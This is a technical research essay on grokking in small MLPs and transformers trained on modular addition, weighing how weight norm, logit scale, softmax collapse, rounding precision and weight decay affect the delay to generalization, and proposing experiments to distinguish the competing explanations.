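Both networks grokked at every norm in the table, so grokking doesn't require a particular norm, though it takes much longer at a high one. In a finer sweep of the MLP, the time to generalize was proportional to e^(7.64ρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by the natural norm, so raising the held norm by 10% of the natural norm roughly doubled the time. This curve explained 99.4% of the variation in log time for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, and the coefficient of ρ was nearly the same at four moduli from 41 to 71. In the transformer the coefficient was about 15, so the same increase multiplied the time by almost five.

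At ρ = 1.30, no MLP grokked before step 20,000, but at least 12 of 16 did by step 30,000, so a run stopped at step 20,000 would have looked like a failure to grok.

The clamp also makes weight decay almost irrelevant, because it immediately restores whatever decay removes. But a fixed norm still limits the solutions available to the network, as ⊥Grad does.

A brief change in the norm had little effect on the delay. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 70% and 130% of the natural norm, the median time to generalize changed only 1.2-fold, because training soon brought the norm back to its usual path. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) gave partly trained transformers the weight norm of another run but kept their own weight direction. Without a clamp on the norm afterwards, the delay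 moved only about 30% of the way towards the other run's. Direction had a much clearer effect on which solution the network reached. In all 40 swaps, the final frequencies resembled those of the run that supplied the direction.

Rescaling the weights thousands of times might disrupt training in itself, whatever norm it maintains. To check this, Truong trained MLPs to step 800, after memorization but before grokking, and continued from the same saved state in four ways:

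| Norm after step 800 | Further steps, modulus 59 | Further steps, modulus 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Held 13% lower | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| Free to fall | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Held where it was | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Held 15% higher | 24,162 | 21,600 |

The runs in the last two rows used the same clamp and differed only in the norm it maintained, so clamping itself can't explain the threefold difference between them. The second and third rows show that the natural fall in the norm shortened the remaining wait by 41% at modulus 59 and by 70% at modulus 97.

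### Dividing the logits by a temperature

None of this shows that the norm itself is responsible, because the clamp changes the logits too. The MLP has three weight matrices, so if it were exactly homogeneous, a 15% larger norm would make its logits 52% larger. The measured increase was 44% at modulus 59 and 36% at modulus 97.

Truong separated the weight norm from the size of the logits by dividing the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. This changes the logits that enter the loss but not the norm. The logit scale in the next table is the length of the vector of divided logits, averaged over all pairs at about the time the network groks. The times are medians over 12 seeds at modulus 59.

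| Held norm | Temperature | Logit scale | Steps to memorize | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1 | 23.9 | 175 | 3,675 |
| 15% higher | 1 | 34.3 | 175 | 12,600 |
| 15% higher | 1.15 | 29.5 | 175 | 9,100 |
| 15% higher | 1.3 | 26.5 | 175 | 6,825 |
| 15% higher | 1.5 | 23.1 | 175 | 4,700 |
| 15% higher | 1.7 | 20.9 | 200 | 3,450 |

Raising the weight norm by 15% increased the time to generalize from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.5 brought their scale back close to its original value, and the time fell to 4,700 steps even though the norm was still 15% higher. The logits had a scale of about 34 to 36 before division at every temperature, so the network did not cancel the effect of the temperature by producing larger logits.

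Interpolating between temperatures 1.3 and 1.5 gives about 5,170 steps at exactly the original logit scale. The share of the added time that the temperature recovers is therefore

(12,600 − 5,170) / (12,600 − 3,675) ≈ 0.83

At modulus 97 the share was 0.89. Truong gives narrow ranges for both figures, 0.82 to 0.85 and 0.88 to 0.91, but these reflect only the variation between seeds, not the uncertainty of the interpolation.

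A logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences, is arguably more natural for a time that grows exponentially with the norm. On that scale, the shares fall to about 0.72 and 0.81. Even with matching logit scales, the networks with the higher norm took 41% longer at modulus 59 and 26% longer at modulus 97.

The temperature hardly changed how long memorization took, which was 175 to 200 steps at modulus 59 and 200 to 250 at modulus 97. It therefore didn't simply speed up all of training. (The norm could not have affected memorization here, since the clamp started only at step 500.)

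These results count against the learning-speed account as the main explanation for these networks. The temperature changes neither the norm nor the learning rate, so each step stays about the same size relative to the weights as long as Adam can rescale the gradients. Relative step size could still explain part of the remaining gap. A 15% larger norm would lengthen the delay by about 15% if successive steps pointed the same way, and by about 32% if they pointed in random directions.

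Truong also combined four norms with three temperatures at each modulus. The logit scale alone explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time to generalize, and adding the norm explained only another 1% to 2%. But the logit scale was measured at the moment of grokking, so it partly depends on when the network groks.

Another of Truong's experiments shows that the logit scale can't be the only thing that affects the delay. Shifting weight from the embedding matrix to the output matrix, with the total norm fixed, cut the time to generalize at modulus 59 from 3,962 to 1,825 steps, while the logit scale barely changed, from 24.5 to 24.8. Three of the 12 networks with the shifted weights failed to grok in time, so the median of 1,825 covers only the other nine. At modulus 97, the same shift cut the time from 1,975 to 1,150 steps, again with almost no change in logit scale.

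### What the large logits do

Truong attributes the effect of large logits to saturation, which is plausible. But if a higher norm raised the typical margin by 5, the exact gradient would shrink about 150-fold, while the time to generalize grew only 3.4-fold. Adam probably made up for most of the shrinkage. Truong doesn't report margins, and the logit scale can't replace them because it includes the logits of wrong answers and of test pairs.

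Large logits could also delay generalization by shrinking the difference in loss between solutions. In the two-circuit example with a squared norm of 200, the memorizing circuit has a cross-entropy of 0.56 and the generalizing circuit has almost none. If the norm rises by 15%, the memorizing circuit's loss falls to 0.14, so switching to the generalizing circuit reduces the loss by only a quarter as much. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.32 brings the memorizing circuit's loss back to 0.56 and restores the original difference.

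At a fixed norm, saturation weakens the same gradient that favours the more efficient circuit, so the temperature test fits both the numerical-stability and circuit-efficiency accounts.

Under squared loss, the weight norm still affected the delay, even though the logit scale stayed near its original value. Raising the norm by 15% increased the time to generalize from 1,175 to 2,225 steps at modulus 59 and from 850 to 1,412 at modulus 97. Truong concludes that the norm must act through a different mechanism here but does not identify it.

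The temperature also shortened training under squared loss, even though it could hardly change the logit scale. At modulus 59, a temperature of 1.7 cut the time from 2,225 to 1,550 steps, reversing about 64% of the increase caused by the higher norm. Most of the gain at modulus 97 came from faster memorization, while nearly all of the gain at modulus 59 came from a shorter delay after memorization. This may be because the network has to produce outputs 1.7 times as large from the same norm, which may force it to learn better features instead of reusing its initial ones. If something similar happens under cross-entropy, the shares of 0.83 and 0.89 overstate the role of saturation.

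### When rounding made grokking faster

Truong repeated two of the clamped settings at modulus 59 in float64 to test whether rounding caused the delay. With the norm held 15% above its natural value, the networks generalized after about 12,750 steps in float32 and 12,160 in float64, and no training examples were in softmax collapse at either precision. Rounding therefore does not explain this threefold delay. The result supports Prieto and colleagues' claim that large logits delay generalization, but here the delay occurred without softmax collapse.

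With the norm 25% above its natural value, the networks generalized after about 25,400 steps in float32, even though 31% of the training examples were in softmax collapse. In float64, they had not generalized by step 60,000. This is the opposite of what the rounding claim would suggest. Partial collapse therefore does not always prevent grokking, and here the rounding error seems to have helped.

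Loss spikes are one possible explanation. Liu and colleagues found that after a spike the logits quickly returned to their earlier size while the weight norm stayed fairly stable. A spike could therefore relieve saturation even when the weight norm is clamped. Truong doesn't report whether the float32 runs had spikes, so this is a guess.

The slow float64 runs may have a separate cause. Barron and colleagues showed that, at the usual ε, Adam can offset saturation only until the margin nears 18. In the runs without collapse, all the margins must have been below the float32 threshold of 16.6, but many were above it at the higher norm. If some of these passed 18, learning in float64 would have slowed sharply.

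Truong calls the float32 result a spurious transition and leaves it out of the fit. The result is misleading as evidence about how the delay depends on the norm, but the float32 networks did reach 90% test accuracy. The comparison covers only one norm at one modulus, and the float64 networks might have generalized later.

It also casts doubt on the upper end of the original exponential curve. Extending the curve from ρ = 1.15 predicts about 27,000 steps at ρ = 1.25, close to the float32 result but less than half the minimum for float64. Truong and colleagues had included ρ = 1.25 in their fit and reported that the delay grew more slowly beyond that point. With less rounding error, the delay may instead grow faster than exponentially. The fit is more reliable up to ρ = 1.15, and Truong's later paper uses only that range.

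### Other networks and other researchers

The precise estimates come from MLPs. Truong repeated the temperature test on a transformer without layer normalization at modulus 59. Raising the norm by 15% increased the time to generalize from 1,238 to 16,112 steps, and a temperature of 1.7 reduced it to 3,462. The effect has the same direction as in the MLPs, but the logit scale no longer tracks the delay. It was 208 in the original runs and 165 in the much slower runs with a higher norm. Truong considers the transformer's logits too erratic to estimate a recovered share.

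Layer normalization weakens the link between norm and delay, as we would expect if the norm matters mainly through the logits. In Truong and colleagues' transformer with layer normalization, holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. But the output matrix had no clearly larger effect than the other groups, even though it comes after the last normalization and so still sets the size of the logits. The logit explanation is therefore incomplete here too.

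The results also depend on the task. On sparse parity, holding the norm high had no more effect than weakening weight decay, but on modular addition it produced delays that did not occur at any tested strength of weight decay.

All these experiments come from one small group, and nobody outside it appears to have repeated the temperature test. The closest to a replication is Howe's (2026) *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, which trained a transformer without layer normalization on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. Howe thanks Truong for comments on a draft, so the work is not completely independent.

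Howe added a second loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of pairs with the same sum. This raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, but 22 of 30 networks still generalized. Howe then imposed the same norms on 15 networks trained with cross-entropy alone, and none generalized within 50,000 epochs. Their logit scale had grown to about 10,000, while the average confidence of the networks with the second loss stayed at around 60% to 70%.

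So networks with a high norm could generalize when their predictions did not saturate. But the second loss also gave the network useful information about the task. When Howe instead grouped the pairs at random, which pushed the networks towards memorization, none of 20 generalized, even though their confidence stayed just as moderate. Howe didn't repeat the runs in float64, and logits in the thousands could easily cause softmax collapse, so rounding may have contributed to the 15 failures.

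Howe (2026) tested the norm clamp more directly in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* With cross-entropy alone, each 10-unit increase in norm made generalization about 31 times slower. This figure is a lower bound because the networks at the highest norms never generalized within the limit. Truong and colleagues' transformer fit implies a factor of about 65 for the same increase, so both found a very steep effect. With the second loss added, Howe's slowdown was only 1.22-fold. Howe used just three seeds at each norm.

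Howe also tested a transformer that had layer normalization inside the network but not before the output. Only two of five networks generalized with the second loss, but all five did when Howe clamped the total norm. Clamping only the output matrix also made them generalize. These results fit the logit explanation better than Truong and colleagues' results with layer normalization do, although five networks is a small sample.

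### Penalizing the logits directly

If large logits cause the delay, a penalty on the logits should be able to replace weight decay. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) shows that such a penalty can produce grokking, but it does so by changing which solution training tends to reach.

They study linear classifiers with two possible answers. For an example with logit z, measured so that a positive value is correct, the loss is

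(1 − α) · log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + α · z²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the loss has a lowest point at a finite value, about 2.8 when α = 0.01. Training then tries to bring every example's logit close to this target instead of making the logits as large as possible.

In Beck and colleagues' main example, one input feature gives the right answer with the same strength every time, and the others are random noise. Without the penalty, a classifier with more than half as many features as training examples can separate the training data using the noise, so it overfits. With the penalty, it can give every example exactly the target logit by relying on the useful feature alone, and no other solution does this as long as there are fewer features than examples. They proved that the classifier with the lowest training loss then has perfect test accuracy for any α above zero.

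When the number of features was 70% of the number of examples and the penalty was weak, the classifier first overfitted and generalized much later. The delay grew without limit as α approached zero. This example has no penalty on the weight norm, and the target logit can be far too small to cause softmax collapse.

So evidence that logit size matters doesn't rule out a regularizer explanation. Here, limiting the logits changes the best solution from one that uses noise to one that ignores it. Prieto and colleagues' networks grokked with a penalty on the logits, which could have helped in this way as well as by keeping the gradients large.

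Beck and colleagues' guarantee is for linear classifiers, which can't learn new features, and they leave networks that can to future work. The guarantee does not carry over directly to modular addition, where label smoothing, one of the penalties their theory covers, kept Prieto and colleagues' networks from generalizing fully.

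## Experiments that would separate the accounts

Two explanations of weight decay compete only if they explain the same aspect of training differently, such as where it ends, what keeps it from getting there, or how fast it goes. Truong makes a similar distinction, calling norm minimization and logit scale "complementary rather than competing" because the first concerns which solution training reaches and the second affects how long it takes.

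The two accounts conflict if each is taken to describe the only necessary role of weight decay. Prieto and colleagues write that gradient descent "leads to grokking by default" unless softmax collapse stops it, so decay should be unnecessary once the collapse is gone. A strict selection account, on which only decay favours the general rule, implies that the same network would never get past memorization without decay, however accurate the arithmetic. Varma and colleagues claim only that efficiency is "at least one part of the true explanation" when decay is present, which is compatible with almost everything in the numerical-stability account.

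### Decay alone changes no predictions

The main argument that the two accounts are compatible starts with a homogeneous network of L layers. A decay step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, and therefore every logit by (1 − ηλ)^L. The largest logit stays the largest on every input, so decay steps without a gradient would not change any test answer. Decay can therefore favor one solution over another only through the loss gradient, which grows when the logits shrink. With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and three layers, one decay step reduces a logit gap of 20 by 0.06 and strengthens the gradient on the correct logit by about 6%.

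The earlier two-weight model shows how this selects a solution. At (4, 0.25), decay shrinks both weights by the same proportion, so w₁ remains 16 times w₂. The product falls slightly below 1, and the loss gradient then increases w₂ 16 times as fast as w₁. Repeating this cycle moves the weights to (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm. In this model, it makes little sense to ask whether decay selects the solution or keeps the gradient nonzero, because the gradient's response to the shrinking selects the solution.

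The argument doesn't imply that weight decay is interchangeable with any other source of gradient, because decay keeps undoing the growth of the logits, while a repaired loss lets them grow freely. Experiments need to test whether gradient descent on the repaired loss finds the general rule without decay.

Real networks also depart from the argument in several ways:

- **Adam.** The decay step in AdamW is still a pure rescaling, though an L2 penalty under Adam is not. But Adam already makes up for small gradients until they near ε, so restoring the gradient matters less.
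- **Biases.** Suppose the weights give two answers logits of 3.0 and 2.0, and the biases add 0 and 0.9. The first answer wins by 3.0 to 2.9. If decay shrinks only the weights' part by 15%, the second wins by 2.6 to 2.55. Truong and colleagues exempt biases from decay, so this could happen in their networks.
- **Normalization.** Decay can also even out attention, and so change what the network computes, as it did in the layer-normalized transformers of Lyle and colleagues.
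- **Unequal decay.** Shrinking one layer more than another still leaves the predictions of a bias-free ReLU network unchanged, but it alters how fast each layer learns next. At a fixed total norm, moving weight from the output to the embedding cut Truong's time to grok from 3,962 to 2,975 steps at modulus 59, and the opposite shift helped too.

One could easily measure how much these departures matter by applying only decay steps to a network saved between memorization and grokking, then counting how many test answers change.

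### What each account predicts

In the table, "selection" means the strict version, and "rounding" means softmax collapse.

| Experiment | Selection | Rounding | Saturation | Learning speed | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decay, repaired loss, small training set | No grokking | Grokking | Grokking, but extremely late | Late grokking, sooner if the learning rate rises with the norm | Partly |
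| Different λ, all margins below the precision threshold | Stronger decay shortens the delay | No effect | Stronger decay shortens the delay | Stronger decay shortens the delay | Partly |
| Higher norm, same logit scale | Little effect | No effect | Little effect | Longer delay | Yes, in small networks |
| Ungrokking with repaired loss | Only with decay | None | None | None | No |
| Penalty on large logits only | No grokking if both solutions can satisfy it | Grokking | Grokking | Late grokking if the norm keeps growing | Partly |
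| Decay switched off after memorization, repaired loss | Progress stops | Progress continues | Progress slows as margins grow | Progress slows as weights grow | No |

### Varying the strength of decay

An experimenter can test the rounding account by varying λ while keeping every training example's margin below the float32 precision threshold. Barron and colleagues' formula gives an equilibrium margin of about 13.8 for ε = 10⁻⁶, well below that threshold. The largest margin matters because an average can hide many collapsed examples. If the collapse rate is zero and stronger decay still shortens the delay, rounding isn't the reason.

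In a sweep reported in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), raising weight decay λ from 0.01 to 0.1 in an MLP trained with cross-entropy cut the time to grok from 10,100 to 2,300 steps, and all five seeds grokked at each setting. Recording the margins in a sweep like this would complete the test.

Varying λ wouldn't separate the other three accounts, because λ also changes the norm. Truong and colleagues' networks had norms of about 49, 55 and 63 when they grokked at λ = 3, 1 and 0.3. By their fitted curve, holding the norm at 63 instead of 49 would lengthen the delay about sevenfold, which is most of the tenfold increase that a 1/λ rule predicts as λ falls from 3 to 0.3.

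### Holding the norm and the logits fixed

Varying λ with the weight norm clamped and the logit scale fixed would not separate the accounts if the clamp rescales all the decayed weights together. Such a clamp cancels nearly all of AdamW's decay, so varying λ would have almost no effect whichever account is right. The remaining effect is the same as dividing the learning rate by 1 − ηλ, which raises it by only 0.1% at η = 0.001 and λ = 1.

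A more useful experiment is to raise the norm and then cancel its side effects one at a time. If we multiply all the weights of a homogeneous network by c, we can compensate by dividing its logits by c^L before the loss, multiplying Adam's learning rate by c, and dividing λ and ε by c. Every step then changes the weights by the same proportion as in the unscaled run, and the predictions stay identical throughout training. The norm can therefore affect grokking in such a network only through the logit scale and the relative step size.

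Truong has run half of this test. For a 15% higher norm and three layers, the right temperature is 1.15³, or about 1.52. At a temperature of 1.5, the networks took 28% longer than at the original norm at modulus 59, and 23% longer at modulus 97. Both delays fall within the 15% to 32% that the smaller relative steps could explain. The test still needs a run with the learning rate also raised by 15%, and a check that the angle turned per step returns to its original value.

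If the extra delay disappears, the norm has no separate effect. If some of the delay remains, the first possible causes to check are the biases and smooth activation function in Truong's networks, and the clamp's late start at step 500. If raising the learning rate alone removed most of the delay, that would be evidence against saturation, but the temperature results make that outcome unlikely.

### Ungrokking without decay

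Ungrokking is the best evidence for selection, so it is worth repeating with the repaired loss. The experimenter would train a network on the whole table modulo 113, continue training on about 500 pairs, and compare λ = 1 with λ = 0. The main measurements would be test accuracy and the share of the logits that comes from the rotation algorithm. If the network kept its accuracy at λ = 1, the original result would have depended on rounding. That seems unlikely, since Barron and colleagues report that Varma's group used float64.

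The run at λ = 0 is harder to interpret. A trained network already has large margins, so without decay it may keep its accuracy only because its weights have almost stopped changing. A further run should divide the gradient by the current loss to keep the steps from vanishing. If accuracy then fell without decay, gradient descent itself would favour memorizing on small datasets, and the strict selection account would be wrong to give decay a unique role.

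These runs also need a control that continues on the full training set. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), an MLP without weight decay grokked and then lost its ability to generalize by about 10 million steps, although its training data never changed. With weight decay of λ = 0.01, its test accuracy stayed high.

### Restraining only the logits

Applying decay to the output layer alone may not limit the logits in a homogeneous network, because training can shrink the output weights and enlarge the hidden ones to compensate. The penalty and the cross-entropy can then both approach zero while the logits keep growing, so the total loss has no minimum. Such a run might still grok early on, but if it didn't, the failure would be hard to interpret.

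A penalty on the logits avoids this problem. Prieto and colleagues' networks grokked with such a penalty, but Beck and colleagues showed that it can also favour the general solution. A better version would penalize only logits above a cap and leave the norm free. A network large enough to memorize the training data could then reach the lowest loss with either the memorizing or the general solution. Grokking with a rising norm would be evidence against strict selection, and measuring the normalized margin would show whether gradient descent was moving towards a more efficient solution anyway.

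### Switching decay off partway

Published experiments come close to this test without running it. Lin and Wang briefly changed weight decay before generalization but never removed it, and *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* removed it only after grokking.

The missing experiment would save a network at several points between memorization and generalization, then continue training from each point with the repaired loss in three ways: with decay, without decay, and without decay but with the norm clamped at its saved value. If the network without decay groks as soon as the one with decay, decay was no longer needed by that point, or was never needed. If it stalls but the clamped network does not, something about the growing norm is responsible. Adding a temperature that holds the logits at their saved scale would then show whether saturation is the cause.

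Test accuracy is a poor measure of progress. In one of Varma and colleagues' runs, the rotation algorithm's logits became larger than the memorizing ones by about step 1,500, but test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. If weight decay were turned off at step 2,000, the network might therefore still generalize, even if decay had been essential earlier.

### The run without decay, in full

The most informative missing experiment would be to train a network with no weight decay and no rounding error on a dataset small enough that grokking usually fails. The natural choice is addition modulo 113, training on 40% of the pairs, because Prieto and colleagues' network stayed at chance on this task with a float64 softmax but grokked with StableMax. The experiment could use their network with two hidden layers of 200 units, which should have no biases so that the normalized margin is well defined.

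A second set of runs could use 30% of the pairs. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted grokking times across 384 configurations of similar networks and found that they are roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount of data. Reducing the training data from 40% to 30% of the pairs should therefore make grokking take about 1.8 times as long.

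Even with a repaired loss, the weights, gradients and Adam's running averages should all be in float64. Adam squares each gradient, and Barron and colleagues note that these squares become too small for float32 at a margin of about 38. Prieto and colleagues found that a simple rewrite of PyTorch's log-softmax kept networks learning after the loss had reached exactly zero, and outperformed the official version on grokking tasks. Every run should therefore use code whose gradients the experimenter has checked against exact values.

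**The runs.** Each row of the next table keeps the changes above it, except that the last row restores ordinary training with decay.

| Run | What changes | If this is the first to grok, decay was mainly needed to |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, standard float32 loss | Nothing | – |
| λ = 0, repaired loss in float64 | No softmax collapse | Prevent rounding errors |
| Gradient divided by the current loss | No overall shrinking of the gradient | Offset saturation |
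| Learning rate raised in proportion to the norm | Constant relative step size | Keep learning fast |
| λ = 1, repaired loss in float64 | Decay | Select the solution |

The third run must calculate the ratio of gradient to loss directly from the margins, because the gradient and the loss can both become too small for even float64 to represent. The closest precedent for this run is Lyu and colleagues' run with a loss-based learning rate. That network grokked, but it had only one hidden layer and used gradient descent. The second run may well fail, as the float64 softmax did.

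If one of the runs without decay groks, that would rule out strict selection for this network, but not selection by gradient descent. If the normalized margin rises well before test accuracy does, the network was already moving towards a more efficient solution. The experimenter should also record the angle turned per step and the share of examples with margins above 16.6, which would have collapsed in float32. Lyle and colleagues' measures of feature change, such as how many hidden units switch on or off for each input, would show whether the network is still reorganizing.

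Three or five seeds are too few. Suppose a network groks in 20% of runs without decay, as the tiny transformer in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* did. All the runs would then fail about half the time with three seeds, a third of the time with five, and 1% of the time with 20. Error bars don't solve this problem because, as *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) points out, resampling three seeds can produce only ten distinct combinations. Each experimental condition should use the same 20 sets of starting weights and training pairs.

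The experimenter should set a limit on training steps in advance, perhaps 2 million, and count a run as grokked when its test accuracy stays above 95% for several checks in a row. Successful runs should continue to the limit, because their test accuracy may later fall.

A run that reaches the limit of 2 million steps without grokking is censored, which in survival analysis means that the study ended before the event happened. It should count as "longer than 2 million steps", and averages should neither drop it nor treat it as a run that took exactly 2 million. The Kaplan–Meier estimator can also use runs that stop early for unrelated reasons, such as lost computing time. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) explains that the estimator multiplies together the fraction of remaining cases that survive each event. Suppose two of 20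 runs grok, six others then lose their computing time, and three of the remaining 12 grok later. The estimated share still not generalizing is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%, whereas counting five successes in 20 would give 75%.

### Telling "never" from "not yet"

Manir and Rupa's sweep shows how a limit on training time can make delayed grokking look like failure. Extrapolating from their runs with stronger weight decay gives a delay of about 440,000 steps at λ = 0.00005, but they stopped training at 400,000. One of the three seeds grokked, after 388,000 steps, and the other two had not grokked when training stopped.

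Training longer helps little once the gradients have fallen below Adam's ε, because ten times as many steps then add only about 2.3 to the margin. Dividing the gradient by the loss is a better way to find out what longer training would do. For gradient descent with very small steps, this changes how fast the weights move but not the path they take, so a network that groks this way would eventually have grokked without the change. That may take too long to matter in practice, as Lyu and colleagues' figure of 10¹⁰⁰ shows. With Adam, the path can change too, so the experiment should include some runs with plain gradient descent.

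Runs with weak decay could also help separate the accounts. Varma and colleagues suggest that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of decay's effect and gradient descent's own preference. If so, the rate of grokking, 1 divided by the time it takes, should be roughly a + bλ. A positive a means that grokking still happens at λ = 0, after about 1/a steps. A straight line through Xu's results from λ = 0.1 to 0.5 reaches zero at about λ = 0.02, so these results show no sign of a positive a. However, Xu's smallest nonzero λ was too large to detect a weak preference, and rounding may have affected the runs. Repeating the sweep with the repaired loss at λ = 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.003 would be more informative. A power law such as Kataria's, in which the time is proportional to λ to the power −0.64, can't be used to test for a positive a because it always gives an infinite delay at λ = 0.

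The same sweep helps interpret a failure to grok at λ = 0. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the delay was about 1,200/λ steps. If that held here, 2 million steps without grokking would mean that any preference remaining without decay is weaker than the effect of a decay of about 0.0006.

A rising normalized margin and a growing share of logits from the rotation algorithm would suggest that a network is still progressing toward grokking, even with test accuracy at chance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tracks another internal quantity, the null-space weight norm, which is meant to capture weights that don't affect the training outputs. After 15,000 epochs on addition modulo 31, this norm was lower in every configuration that grokked than in any that only memorized. Early in training, however, no common threshold separated the two groups, so a single early reading can't replace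 a long run.

Finally, the experimenter can switch on weight decay in the networks that failed to grok without it. If they then grok about as quickly as networks that had decay from the start, the long run without it did no lasting damage to their ability to learn the rule. If they don't, they may have failed at λ = 0 because they could no longer learn, and the failure would be weak evidence of which solution gradient descent prefers.
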